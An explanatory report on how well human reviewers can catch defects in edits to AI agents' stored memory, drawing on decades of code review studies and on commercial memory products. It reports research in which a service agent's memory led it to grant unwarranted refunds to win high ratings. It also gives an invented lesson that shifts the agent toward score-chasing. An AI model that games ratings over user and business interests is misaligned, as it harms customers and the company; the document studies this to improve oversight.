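# What code review research says about human review of agent memory edits

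## Agent memory edits and how code review is measured

Agent memory is text that an AI agent stores and reads again in later tasks. An AI agent here is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a code editor or a company's customer database. Without stored text, the agent would start every session afresh, so developers give it files or a database for notes, such as how a project names its log files, what a customer prefers or which approach failed last week. Each entry, called a lesson, states a fact, a rule or a way of working in ordinary language.

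Some products let a person look over changes to the lessons before the agent uses them. The largest body of evidence relevant to how much that person is likely to catch comes from code review, in which programmers check one another's changes. Researchers have studied code review for about fifty years.

### How a lesson gets written and read again

*Memorix* (2026) counts all state that survives from one session to the next as agent memory. This includes instruction files, text files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that tell a coding agent how to behave in a project. The agent's software loads such a file in full before work begins. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found five agents that keep nothing between tasks and five command-line agents that keep a memory. In two of the agents with memory, Cline and Gemini CLI, the language model writes its own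 standing instructions.

Agents in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, have a tool for storing memories, which they call when they find something likely to matter in later tasks. In an example that GitHub published, Copilot is reviewing a change that updates the same version number in three files. It stores an entry with four fields: a subject, the fact that the three numbers must match, the file and line of each number, and a reason (mismatched versions can cause failures or subtle bugs). An agent that later changes one of the numbers will have the entry in its prompt, so it can change the other two as well.

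Lessons also come from consolidation, in which a language model rewrites past experience or older entries into shorter, more general lessons. This rewriting sometimes damages the content.

A wrong lesson stored in an agent's memory can do harm repeatedly, unlike a single wrong answer. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which the agent's decisions determine what goes into memory and the contents of memory shape its next decisions, so that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream."

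Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, where they simulated 100 rounds of conversation between customers and a service agent that kept a record of past cases and the feedback on them. Every ten rounds, they gave the agent ten test requests and counted the unsafe responses. The agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Using the logs, they traced the collapse to an unreasonable refund the agent had granted between rounds 50 and 60. The customer had rated it highly, and the agent had begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Every statement in that lesson could be true, since the refund did bring a high rating, but the agent's aim had shifted from solving the customer's problem within the company's rules to collecting good scores.

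In a broader test, the same team prepared 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a handmade history of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the good track record over the interest of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the memory, no model did so. Because the team wrote the histories itself, the 60% measures how readily a model follows a bad precedent, not how often bad precedents occur in real use. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat memories as references and not as rules, the average rate of unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

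Software can protect some properties of an agent's memory automatically. The system in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) rejects faulty edits and keeps the previous state. Its checks protect the structure of the documents and the links from each entry to its evidence. Whether an entry represents that evidence correctly still depends on the model, and a human reviewer might be able to check this.

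### Products that put a person in the loop

A memory edit is a proposed set of additions, changes and deletions to agent memory. The reviewer sees it as a diff, which shows the old text against the new. Existing products come close to this in different ways.

Augment Code, a maker of coding agents, released Memory Review in September 2025. Before that, according to the company's *How we built Memory Review* (2025), its agents saved memories automatically, and unnecessary and low-quality entries piled up. Users could check them only by opening the raw file. Now the agent drafts a memory, and the summary of the turn shows that it is pending. Users can click to open the draft in the chat, then approve, edit or discard it. They see each new memory soon after the conversation that produced it, which should help them review it. But the company also designed the step to be light enough not to interrupt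 their work, and its account doesn't report how many drafts users reject or how many bad ones they let through.

Anthropic's version works on a larger scale. Developers use its service Claude Managed Agents to run agents built on the Claude models. The service keeps lessons in a memory store, a collection of text documents that the agent sees as a folder of files. In May 2026 Anthropic added a consolidation process called "dreaming". According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), customers can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes before they take effect. As Anthropic's *Dreams* describes it, a dream takes an existing store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions, and runs for minutes to a few hours. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights in a second store, leaving the first unchanged. A person can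 then inspect the second store and either attach it to future sessions or discard it.

A dream produces a whole new store rather than a diff, so a reviewer who wants to see what changed would have to compare the old and new stores side by side, and a store can hold up to 10,000 memories. Agents can also change memory outside of dreams. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, they have write access by default and save lessons during their sessions. Those writes take effect without the review of a dream's output.

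The safeguards for these writes come afterwards. Every change creates a separate version that later edits do not overwrite, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says developers can use an audit log to tell which agent and session a memory came from. There is no restore button, so to roll back, someone has to retrieve the old version and write its text into the store again. Versions may be deleted after 30 days, but the recent versions of a live memory are kept as long as the memory exists. Rolling back repairs the store but does not undo what the agent did in the meantime.

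Outside these commercial services, human review seems to be rare. Munirathinam (2026) claims in *memorywire* that no well-known open-source memory framework has a person review a write before it enters long-term storage. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from a single independent author who is proposing a remedy. His remedy is close to code review. The software computes a diff, hides the proposed write from the agent, and commits it once a reviewer approves. An optional setting lets the software approve a type of change by itself after the reviewer has made enough consistent decisions, which saves effort but removes the reviewer from the cases that look most routine.

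Copilot relies on people much less. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced in March 2026 that individual subscribers no longer had to switch memory on. The main safeguard for facts about a project is an automatic check. The agent looks up the lines of code that an entry cites and uses the entry only if the current code still supports it. According to GitHub, the system deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, and a project's owners can read and delete the rest, but only after they have been saved. A user's personal preferences have no code to check against, so the model decides whether they still apply.

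Copilot's command-line version asks the user for permission before storing a memory. Since May 2026, the prompt has also stated who will see the entry, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). However, GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* lists memory updates among the actions for which the user can choose "don't ask again in this repo".

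GitHub tested the automatic check by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents found the contradictions in all test cases, but does not give the number of cases. This is encouraging for facts about code, but the check cannot verify a lesson on when to offer a refund, because such a lesson has no line of code to cite.

### From inspections to the review of a diff

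*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal procedure that IBM had used for several years. An inspection team has about four members: a moderator, the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. Each member first studies the material alone, using checklists and a ranking of the errors found most often in earlier inspections. At the meeting, one member paraphrases the material piece by piece, covering every branch of the logic, while the team looks for errors and leaves the solutions for later. The author then fixes the errors and the moderator checks the fixes. Fagan limited sessions to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. The whole procedure took 90 to 100 person-hours for systems software. Fagan also mentions successful inspections of designs written in English prose, the closest thing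 in his account to a written lesson, but gives no separate results for them.

Most teams now use a lighter form of review, with no fixed rules and usually no meeting. Davila and Nunes (2021) analysed 139 papers on this practice in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*. A developer submits a small change with a short description. On GitHub, the two together form a pull request, which others can review before anyone merges the change into the project. One or more other developers read the diff in their own time, comment on particular lines, and accept the change, reject it or ask for rework. Reviewing a memory edit is much closer to this practice than to Fagan's, because one person reads a diff and clicks a button, although the change was written by a language model.

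### Effectiveness, efficiency and density

A defect is anything in a change that would make the software or the agent behave wrongly. Researchers use three defect-based measures of code review. Detection effectiveness is the share of all defects present that reviewers find. Review efficiency is the number of defects found per hour of reviewing, and defect density is the number found per thousand lines reviewed.

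Suppose that a change of 400 lines contains ten defects and that two people review it separately:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Defects found | 5 | 2 |
| Detection effectiveness | 5 / 10 = 50% | 2 / 10 = 20% |
| Review efficiency | 5 / 2 = 2.5 per hour | 2 / 0.5 = 4 per hour |
| Defect density | 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 per thousand lines | 2 / 0.4 = 5 per thousand lines |

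Ben is the more efficient reviewer, but he lets eight defects through. A manager might also take his density of five defects per thousand lines as a sign of cleaner code, though the code is the same. Fagan used density to choose error-prone parts of a program for a second inspection, and noted that the ranking holds only if the inspections were about equally thorough.

Effectiveness is the measure that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a memory edit after review, and it is the hardest to obtain. Ordinary projects record time, lines and defects found, but they can't record the total number of defects present because some may have been missed by everyone.

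Fagan's best-known figure, an "error detection efficiency" of 82% for a program at the insurer Aetna, is the share of known errors that inspections found. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, testing found another 8, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none, so the figure is 38 out of 46. If another ten per thousand had gone unnoticed, the true share would have been 38 out of 56, or 68%. Careless testing would have raised the published figure, because errors that testers overlook are left out of the total.

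Experimenters solve this problem by seeding a text with a known number of defects and counting how many reviewers find. This makes the denominator certain, though the result still depends on which defects they plant, and the text may contain others that nobody counted. Records of everyday reviews can't provide such a denominator, so figures for effectiveness in the strict sense have to come from experiments.

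### An invented memory edit

In an invented example, a company that sells online subscriptions runs a customer support agent. After a month of conversations, consolidation produces a memory edit with twelve changed lessons, which a support manager has to approve. Nine of the changes are sound, such as better wording for a greeting or a new address for a form, and the other three each contain a defect.

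| Lesson | Old text | New text | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Customers can claim a refund within 30 days of purchase. | Customers can claim a refund within 60 days of purchase. | The period is still 30 days. |
| 7 | For accounts on the old plan, cancelling ends access at once. Warn the customer first. | Cancelling ends access at once. Warn the customer first. | Accounts on the new plan keep their access until the end of the month. |
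| 11 | When a customer is upset, find out what went wrong and try to fix it. | When a customer is upset, offer a refund early, it raises satisfaction scores. | The company's policy file allows the agent to offer a refund only if a fix has failed. |

Lesson 4 states a wrong fact, and a manager who knows the refund period can spot the error without any other information.

Lesson 7 has lost its applicability condition, the part of a lesson that says when it holds. The new sentence reads well by itself, so a reviewer can notice the defect only by seeing the deleted words and remembering that the two plans differ. An audit of two personal agents in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found signs that memory can lose information this way, keeping the content of a proposal but dropping the conditions for its validity.

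Lesson 11 follows the pattern of the refund experiment by Shao and colleagues. It may well be true as a remark about satisfaction scores, but it changes what the agent is trying to achieve. It also conflicts with a policy file that the diff does not show because the edit leaves that file unchanged. Software researchers call such a fault a delocalized defect, which a reader can see only by comparing separate parts of the text or code.

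Since we know the case has three defects, the manager's effectiveness is easy to compute. If she spends six minutes on the edit, corrects the refund period and approves the other eleven lessons unchanged, her review efficiency is ten defects an hour and her detection effectiveness is one in three.

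## Project records on change size, reviewing speed and the defects found

The support manager in the example spent six minutes on twelve changed lessons. A popular rule among software teams is that a reviewer should take on at most 200 to 400 lines of code at once, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. The rule comes from the records of one project at Cisco Systems that ended in 2006. Such records cover thousands of real changes made under ordinary working conditions, but they don't show how many defects the reviewers missed. The conclusions therefore depend a good deal on which ratios one calculates from change size, reviewing time and defects found.

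### The Cisco study

*The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection, is SmartBear's summary of its study of the Cisco team behind MeetingPlace, a teleconferencing product. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change before it entered the shared code, completing 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines. They used Code Collaborator, a review tool sold by SmartBear, which showed the old and new code side by side and recorded the lines under review, the hours spent and the defects logged. The average review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the upper limit SmartBear later recommended, although a few huge changes may account for much of that.

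SmartBear had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that this was a study of lightweight review "using our tool". SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* still claims that lightweight review finds just as many bugs as formal inspection in less than 20% of the time. The Cisco project is weak evidence that the two methods find equal numbers of bugs, because nobody formally inspected the same code for comparison.

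The full account is in a chapter of SmartBear's book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a sceptical blog post about the chapter, the developers' own defect log was too unreliable to use. SmartBear therefore read the discussions in 300 of the 2,500 reviews, chosen at random. It defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so improving a variable name counted the same as fixing a crash. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines. No defects were found in 61% of the reviews, and the rest had between 10 and 130 per thousand lines.

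SmartBear based its advice on these figures. Defect density was high in changes of fewer than 200 lines and dropped steeply above that, so the company called 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, while 87% of the reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer than average. The AgileConnection summary derives the time limit from the limits on size and speed, since reading 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour. SmartBear adds that concentration generally fades after 60 to 90 minutes, which is not far from Fagan's two-hour limit for inspection meetings.

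### What a falling density can show

Since defect density divides by lines, it falls as changes get larger even if reviewers find the same number of defects every time. Suppose that a reviewer finds five defects in a change of 100 lines and five in a change of 500:

| | 100 lines | 500 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 5 | 5 |
| Defect density | 50 per thousand lines | 10 per thousand lines |
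| Effectiveness if every 100 lines contain 10 defects | 5 / 10 = 50% | 5 / 50 = 10% |
| Effectiveness if each change contains 10 defects | 5 / 10 = 50% | 5 / 10 = 50% |

SmartBear treats defect density as a measure of the reviewer's effectiveness, which works only if large changes contain as many defects per line as small ones. If they do, a 500-line change contains five times as many defects as a 100-line change, and a reviewer who still finds only five has found a smaller share of them. But large changes often include moved, bulk-renamed or tool-generated code, which may have few defects per line. The reviewer could then be just as effective on 500 lines as on 100. The reported density equals the reviewer's effectiveness multiplied by the density of defects actually present, and the Cisco records contain only this product.

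The limit of 200 lines has even weaker support. If reviewers found five defects in every change, the density would be 50 per thousand lines at 100 lines, 25 at 200, 12.5 at 400 and about 6 at 800. On a chart, the curve would fall steeply and then flatten, which would make it look as if reviewers gave up somewhere between 200 and 400 lines, even though nothing about the reviewers had changed. Small changes also produce extreme values, since a single defect in a ten-line change is a density of 100 per thousand lines.

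The advice on speed has a related problem. Reviewing speed is lines divided by time, and defect density is defects divided by lines, so the two tend to move in opposite directions simply because of how they are calculated. If two people each review for an hour and find three defects, one in 150 lines and the other in 600, the first has a speed of 150 lines an hour and a density of 20 defects per thousand lines, while the second has a speed of 600 and a density of 5. The second person looks careless by comparison, although both found the same number of defects in the same time.

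Defects per hour avoids this problem because it does not depend on line counts. SmartBear reports that 94% of reviews stayed under 20 defects an hour whatever their size, and concludes that reviewers find defects at a constant rate of about 15 an hour. Staying under the same limit is poor evidence for a constant rate, especially when most reviews found no defects. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the study's other results. Defect density is defects per hour divided by lines per hour, and SmartBear found no clear relation between the size of a change and the speed of reading. If neither figure depended on size, density should not have depended on it either. The data may have been too scattered to show a relation that existed.

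The remaining conclusion is modest: a reviewer with an hour has less time for each line of a large change and will probably miss more defects. Splitting the change into five parts helps if she then spends more than an hour in total, but may help little if she spends twelve minutes on each part. Experiments with seeded defects could test whether size does harm beyond reducing the time per line.

Later accounts state the rule more firmly than the data support. SmartBear says that reviewing 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes "should yield 70-90% defect discovery". That figure cannot come from the Cisco study, which did not count missed defects. SmartBear's description of a white paper gives the defect density as "almost zero after 400" lines. Atlassian, another software company, tells developers that most bugs "are found in the first 200 lines", which turns a comparison between small and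 large changes into a claim about where bugs are found within one change. The 400-line limit still appears in recent guidance. *Code Review Best Practices That Actually Scale* (Shah, 2026), a guide from Augment Code, recommends a software check that blocks larger changes.

### Notes from the author

One result from Cisco bears on memory edits more directly than the line counts do. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change to reviewers. Reviewers never found more than 30 defects per thousand lines in these reviews, and most often they found none.

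SmartBear considered two explanations. Authors may notice and fix their own mistakes while writing the notes, before the review. Or the notes may lead reviewers to check only whether the code does what the author says it does, not whether it should. The company read 300 reviews with such notes and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or raised points about other parts of the code. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* leans towards the second and raises the question of how often reviewers found defects in the lines that the notes explained, which SmartBear's study does not report.

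A language model can attach a fluent reason to every lesson it changes. If SmartBear is right, the good effect at Cisco came from authors rereading and correcting their work, but a model can write a reason without rereading or correcting anything. The bad effect can occur whenever a reviewer finds the reason convincing. In the invented edit, a note on lesson 11 might truthfully explain that early refunds raise satisfaction scores, without prompting the manager to check the policy file.

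### Evidence from other projects

Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied reviews with data from the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers log the time they spend on their own programs and the defects they make. *Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development* (Witter dos Santos and Nunes, 2018) cites them for the view that good coverage requires a limit on the lines one person reviews per hour. Such logs suit the question better than Cisco's because they also include defects found after the review. But the programmers were checking their own work, whereas a person who approves a memory edit is checking a model's.

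Witter dos Santos and Nunes examined 8,329 reviews from a company that was writing an operating system for routers and switches. The project had 201 members in four cities. The researchers sorted the changes into 13 groups by size and found that larger changes drew fewer comments per 100 lines, until the decline levelled off at around 600 lines. This measure has the same denominator problem as defect density. They also counted each vote as a comment, which makes the problem worse because a bare approval adds 10 comments per 100 lines on a ten-line change and 0.2 on a 500-line change.

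Their figures on participation are more convincing because participation is not measured in lines. A smaller share of invited reviewers responded to large changes, mainly those above 600 lines. The researchers suggest that large changes put people off. The software automatically invited people who had recently worked on the affected files, so it may instead have invited more people with little stake in the outcome when a change touched many files.

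They also found that changes of 601 to 800 lines took only about twice as long to get through review as changes a tenth of that size. The researchers measured calendar days, and a change can wait for days before anyone opens it, so reviewers did not necessarily skim the large ones. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) covers 826,259 pull requests in popular GitHub projects and reports no link between smaller size and faster merging. If waiting makes up most of the time, neither result is much evidence of how closely reviewers read the changes.

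In *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) modelled the number of issues discussed in each review, without dividing it by the number of lines, for six large projects including Linux and the Apache web server. Their measure has other weaknesses, because an issue can be a question or a false alarm, and they left out changes that nobody answered. Such projects also expect contributions to be small and self-contained, so the very large changes that the Cisco rule is meant to discourage may be uncommon there.

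Counts per review and counts per line can give opposite impressions of the same work. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, modelled 973 tasks from ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality. Developers made more changes during review to tasks that altered more files or had more churn, a count of textual changes between two versions. In the model, each additional 100 units of churn multiplies the expected number of review changes by about 1.3. When a task grows from 100 units to 200, reviews therefore produce about 30% more changes in twice as much text, which means fewer changes per line. Because this effect compounds, the model implies more changes per line for very large tasks, and it can't establish how reviewers cope with those.

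Shah cites an analysis by Kononenko and colleagues of 28,127 reviews at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of the reviewed changes still introduced bugs. The reviewer's workload was among the factors associated with this outcome. The 54% is a share of changes, so it does not show what proportion of defects reviewers caught. A change that still introduced a bug would count the same whether the reviewer had removed nine of its ten defects or none.

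### Where the defects that reviewers find are

A more recent figure seems to support the Cisco rule. The online chapter *Modern Code Review* states that 66% to 75% of all defects are detected in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. It attributes this figure to *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* (Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues, 2025), a study of 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source projects.

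According to the abstract of that study, Mariotto and colleagues had a language model score the quality of pull requests against six software engineering skills. They then compared how six language models rewrite pull request descriptions, and asked 38 software professionals to rate the results. The abstract does not mention defects by size of change or a 400-line limit. The chapter also cites Shah's guide for the rule, but the guide's current version, updated in August 2026, has no such percentage either. The figure is best not used until someone identifies the count behind it.

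Even a sound figure of this kind would not support the rule. The share of found defects that falls into one size band depends heavily on how many defects were there to begin with. In an invented project, reviewers might do as follows:

| Size of change | Defects present | Defects found | Share of all found | Detection effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 lines | 20 | 18 | 18% | 90% |
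| 200 to 400 lines | 700 | 70 | 70% | 10% |
| Over 400 lines | 60 | 12 | 12% | 20% |

The middle size band accounts for 70% of the defects the reviewers found. They also did worst there, missing 630 defects, compared with two in the small changes.

### What reviewers mostly change

Reviewers find both functional issues, which would make the software behave wrongly, and maintainability issues, which would only make it harder to read or extend. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified the problems that reviewers raised at a university and in three industrial systems. According to Beller and colleagues, Mäntylä and Lassenius found about three maintainability issues for every functional one.

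Review comments are an imperfect guide to results, because programmers ignore some of them and also make changes nobody asked for. Beller and colleagues therefore compared the code before and after review. They considered more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review continuously, but found that only two, ConQAT and the molecular simulation program GROMACS, did so for every change. They classified more than 1,400 changes by hand, in three samples from these projects. In the three samples, 69%, 75% and 81% of the changes concerned maintainability. Changes that were both functional and maintainability-related were counted as functional, so these shares are, if anything, slightly low. The most common type of change was correcting code comments, at about 20%, followed by renaming variables and other parts of the program, at about 10%.

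Bacchelli and Bird (2013) examined what developers at Microsoft expected from code review and what they got. According to the chapter *Modern Code Review*, developers named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but they found mostly small logic errors and rarely deep design flaws. The chapter draws on this study and two others to report that 14% to 25% of review comments point out functional defects. The range is rough because one of the other studies, by Beller and colleagues, counted code changes rather than comments.

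Tests may have removed many functional defects before review, so the three-to-one ratio in what reviewers raise does not mean that they overlook such defects. In the project that Witter dos Santos and Nunes studied, software compiled and tested each change before review, usually in less than 15 minutes, and rejected any change that failed a critical test. A lesson about refunds typically reaches its reviewer without a comparable test, so the reviewer is the first to check its content as well as its wording.

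The distinction also works differently in agent memory. A programmer can correct a code comment or rename a variable consistently, and the program will run exactly as before. No part of a lesson is safe to reword like this, because the agent reads all of it. Removing the words "for accounts on the old plan" from lesson 7 of the invented edit looks like the tidying that fills most code reviews, but it causes the agent to give new customers a false warning. If reviewers bring the habits of code review to memory edits, many of their comments will probably be about phrasing, and those comments could introduce real defects as well as catch them.

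### Lines of code and lessons

The figure of 400 lines of code does not convert readily into a safe number of lessons, because even lines of code vary in how much effort they take to review. *Modern Code Review* contrasts 400 lines that declare a well-documented interface, which take little effort to check, with 50 lines that alter a complex parallel algorithm. *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* describes Fagan's procedure as suitable for up to 250 lines "of prose or source code", but the two kinds of line are not equivalent, because programmers choose where a line of code ends and line breaks in prose often depend on the width of the window.

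The Cisco figures make little sense when applied to the support manager's edit. If each of the twelve lessons fits on one line, she would need less than two minutes to review them all at 400 lines an hour, so her six minutes look generous. But SmartBear also advises spending at least five minutes on any change, even a single line, so she would need an hour if each lesson counts as a separate change. She found one defect in twelve lines, or 83 per thousand, which is more than twice the Cisco average, although she missed two of the three defects. If a narrower window split each lesson across two lines, her defect density would drop to 42 per thousand.

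The length of a lesson also has little to do with how much work it takes to check. Lesson 4 takes a few seconds to check for anyone who remembers the refund period. Lesson 11 is about as long, but to check it the manager has to think of the policy file, find it and read it.

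## Experiments on change size, order, fatigue and rare defects

Experiments with planted defects can show whether reviewers miss a larger share of the defects in a large change, which the Cisco records could not. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli gave each reviewer one small change and two large ones so they could compare the same person's performance at both sizes.

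### One small change and two large ones

The experiment ran in a web browser for six weeks in 2017. Participants reviewed real changes to jEdit, a text editor for programmers that none of them had ever contributed to. The small change let users rearrange the columns in the editor's file browser. Large change A moved file operations to a new programming interface, and large change B extended the search function. Baum and colleagues asked participants to report only errors in how the program would behave, and set no time limit. Fifty people finished, 46 of them professionals:

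| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Separate changed parts | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| Defects present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Mean defects found | 1.76 | 3.16 | 3.5 |
| Detection effectiveness | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Mean time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |

Reviewers found more defects in the large changes but also missed more, about six on average compared with about one in the small changes. They found 9.5 defects an hour in the large changes, down from 15.7 in the small ones. This conflicts with SmartBear's conclusion that reviewers find about 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the change.

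The averages depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted, so they also compared a single type of mistake at both sizes. A function that moves a column needs two numbers, the old position and the new one. If a programmer passes them in the wrong order, the program moves the wrong column. The small change contained one swap of this kind, and change A contained two. Reviewers found the swap in the small change 38 times out of 50. Half of them reviewed change A before change B and half after it, which gives four comparisons of 25 people each:

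| | Found only the swap in the small change | Found only the swap in change A | Found both | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First swap, A before B | 10 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Second swap, A before B | 11 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| First swap, A after B | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Second swap, A after B | 12 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

The statistical test ignores people who found both swaps or neither, because they provide no information about the effect of size. In the top row, that leaves ten people, and all ten found only the swap in the small change. If size made no difference, this result would be as likely as tossing ten heads in a row, about one in a thousand.

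Everyone reviewed the small change first, which is a weakness in the design because reviewers might have missed the later swaps out of tiredness. But they did about as well on change A when it came last as when it came second, which suggests that tiredness explains little of the gap. The swaps may also have differed in difficulty, since the two pieces of code to compare in the small change were in neighbouring parts.

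Reviewers might be less effective on large changes only because they spend less time on each line. Participants spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change, 3 on change A and 7 on change B, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of less time per line. Baum and colleagues looked for signs of mental overload by checking whether people with a smaller working memory lost more effectiveness on the large changes, and found no clear difference. Reviewers may have decided that a long change wasn't worth the same care.

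Based on this experiment, a reviewer should catch a larger share of the defects in a short memory edit than in a long one. The direction is fairly safe, since the effect was large and the same people reviewed changes of different sizes. The percentages don't carry over, and it isn't clear which of the three changes the support manager's edit resembles. Her twelve lessons take up fewer lines than the small change but contain almost as many separate points as change A, and nobody has tested whether lines or points matter more.

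Splitting a long memory edit should be easier than splitting a code change, because most lessons make sense on their own. But two contradictory lessons could end up in different batches, so the reviewer would never see them together.

### Defects that need a comparison

Six of the 22 defects in the three changes were delocalized, including all three swaps. The average reviewer found 76% of the delocalized defects in the small change, 35% in change A and 21% in change B, compared with 50%, 35% and 41% of the other defects. Delocalized defects were not always harder to find. Reviewers found them most often in the small change, where there was little else to read, and least often in change B, which had the most separate parts. Each change had only one to three delocalized defects, so the percentages for them are rough.

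Working memory, the short-term store people use while processing information, seems to matter for finding delocalized defects in particular. After the reviews, 45 participants took a test in which they memorized letters while doing sums. Baum and colleagues compared the participants' scores with the number of defects each had found. Kendall's correlation was 0.24 for delocalized defects and about zero for the others. Ignoring ties, 0.24 means that in about 62% of pairs of participants, the one with the better memory score also found more delocalized defects.

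The link is modest, and other traits of good reviewers might explain it. Reviewing time was a stronger predictor. In a model for all defects, each extra 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect found. Finding more defects could partly explain the longer reviewing times, because reviewers need time to write each one down.

Lesson 7 in the invented memory edit requires this kind of comparison. The diff shows the old and new wording side by side, as in the small change, so the manager may have a reasonable chance if the edit is short and she reads the old text at all.

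Lesson 11 is a harder case than any in the experiment. Baum and colleagues made sure participants could notice every defect from the code on the page, but Lesson 11 has to be checked against a policy file that isn't in the diff. Even the 21% for change B is probably too optimistic for defects like this. Showing the relevant policy next to the lesson would give reviewers the kind of comparison the participants faced. That seems sensible, though the experiment did not test it.

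### The second large review

The same experiment gives some evidence on fatigue. Baum and colleagues randomized the order of the two large changes, so differences in difficulty should roughly cancel out. From the first large review to the second, the mean time fell 31%, from 30.0 to 20.7 minutes, and the mean number of defects found fell 19%, from 3.68 to 2.98. Reviewers therefore found slightly more defects per minute in the second review. They seem to have stopped sooner, and there is no sign that they read less well. The number of delocalized defects they found hardly changed.

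The decline came earlier than SmartBear's advice would suggest, which allows 60 to 90 minutes before concentration fades. The average participant started the second large review after less than 40 minutes of reviewing and finished it before 60 minutes, not counting the questions between reviews. Tiredness may not fully explain the decline, since participants had also learned how the tool worked and may have wanted to finish. Review time fell less among 16 developers who took part one at a time in a quiet room at a software company than among people who took part online. How tired people said they felt beforehand had little to do with how many defects they found.

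Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, only 50 completed all three reviews. Twenty-four dropped out during the first large review and 13 during the second. The dropouts had done worse on average on the small change and had less reviewing practice. The 50 finishers were probably better reviewers than the group that started, so their detection rates are likely higher than those of reviewers in general. The experiment probably also understates fatigue, because the averages leave out people who lost patience and quit.

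Baum and colleagues also counted people as dropouts if they spent less than five minutes on a review and wrote no remarks, so some of those dropouts had not left. That is reasonable in an experiment about finding defects, but in a product, a person who reads for two minutes and clicks "approve" has completed the review. The 35% for large changes therefore covers people who made an effort and does not measure habitual approval.

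A manager who reviews several memory edits in a row will probably spend less time on the later ones and miss more problems in them. This follows fairly directly from the experiment, although its participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code. A manager who is responsible for the agent's mistakes has more reason to keep reviewing carefully than they did, but may also be busy with other work.

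### First and last in the list

GitHub and similar tools list the changed files in a review alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied whether a file's position affects how well people review it.

The researchers began with 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers controlled for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained tests. Test files tend to come late in the alphabet and attract fewer comments. The correlation between position and comments was weak, at about -0.2. The number of comments is also a poor measure of missed defects, because a file with nothing wrong may receive none.

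The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 106 people, most of them software developers. Each reviewed a change with five files of similar length. Two of the files contained one defect each, and the researchers randomly put one of these files first and the other last. In one file, customers at membership level 2 did not get a discount that the description promised. In the other, a missing command doubled the shipping cost to the United Kingdom. The participants did not know that the researchers had planted defects.

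| | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Doubled shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount is statistically significant. The one for the shipping cost could easily be due to chance, but an experiment of this size can't rule out a real effect.

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the missing discount were 64% lower when its file came last. The odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who did not, so they fell from 34/22, or 1.55, to 18/32, or 0.56. The probability of finding it fell from 61% to 36%, a relative drop of about 40%. Later authors sometimes confuse odds with probability and report that reviewers were 64% less likely to find defects in the last file, without mentioning that only one of the two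 defects showed a clear effect.

Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. When the researchers asked them whether the position of each defect had affected their chances of finding it, about three quarters said no.

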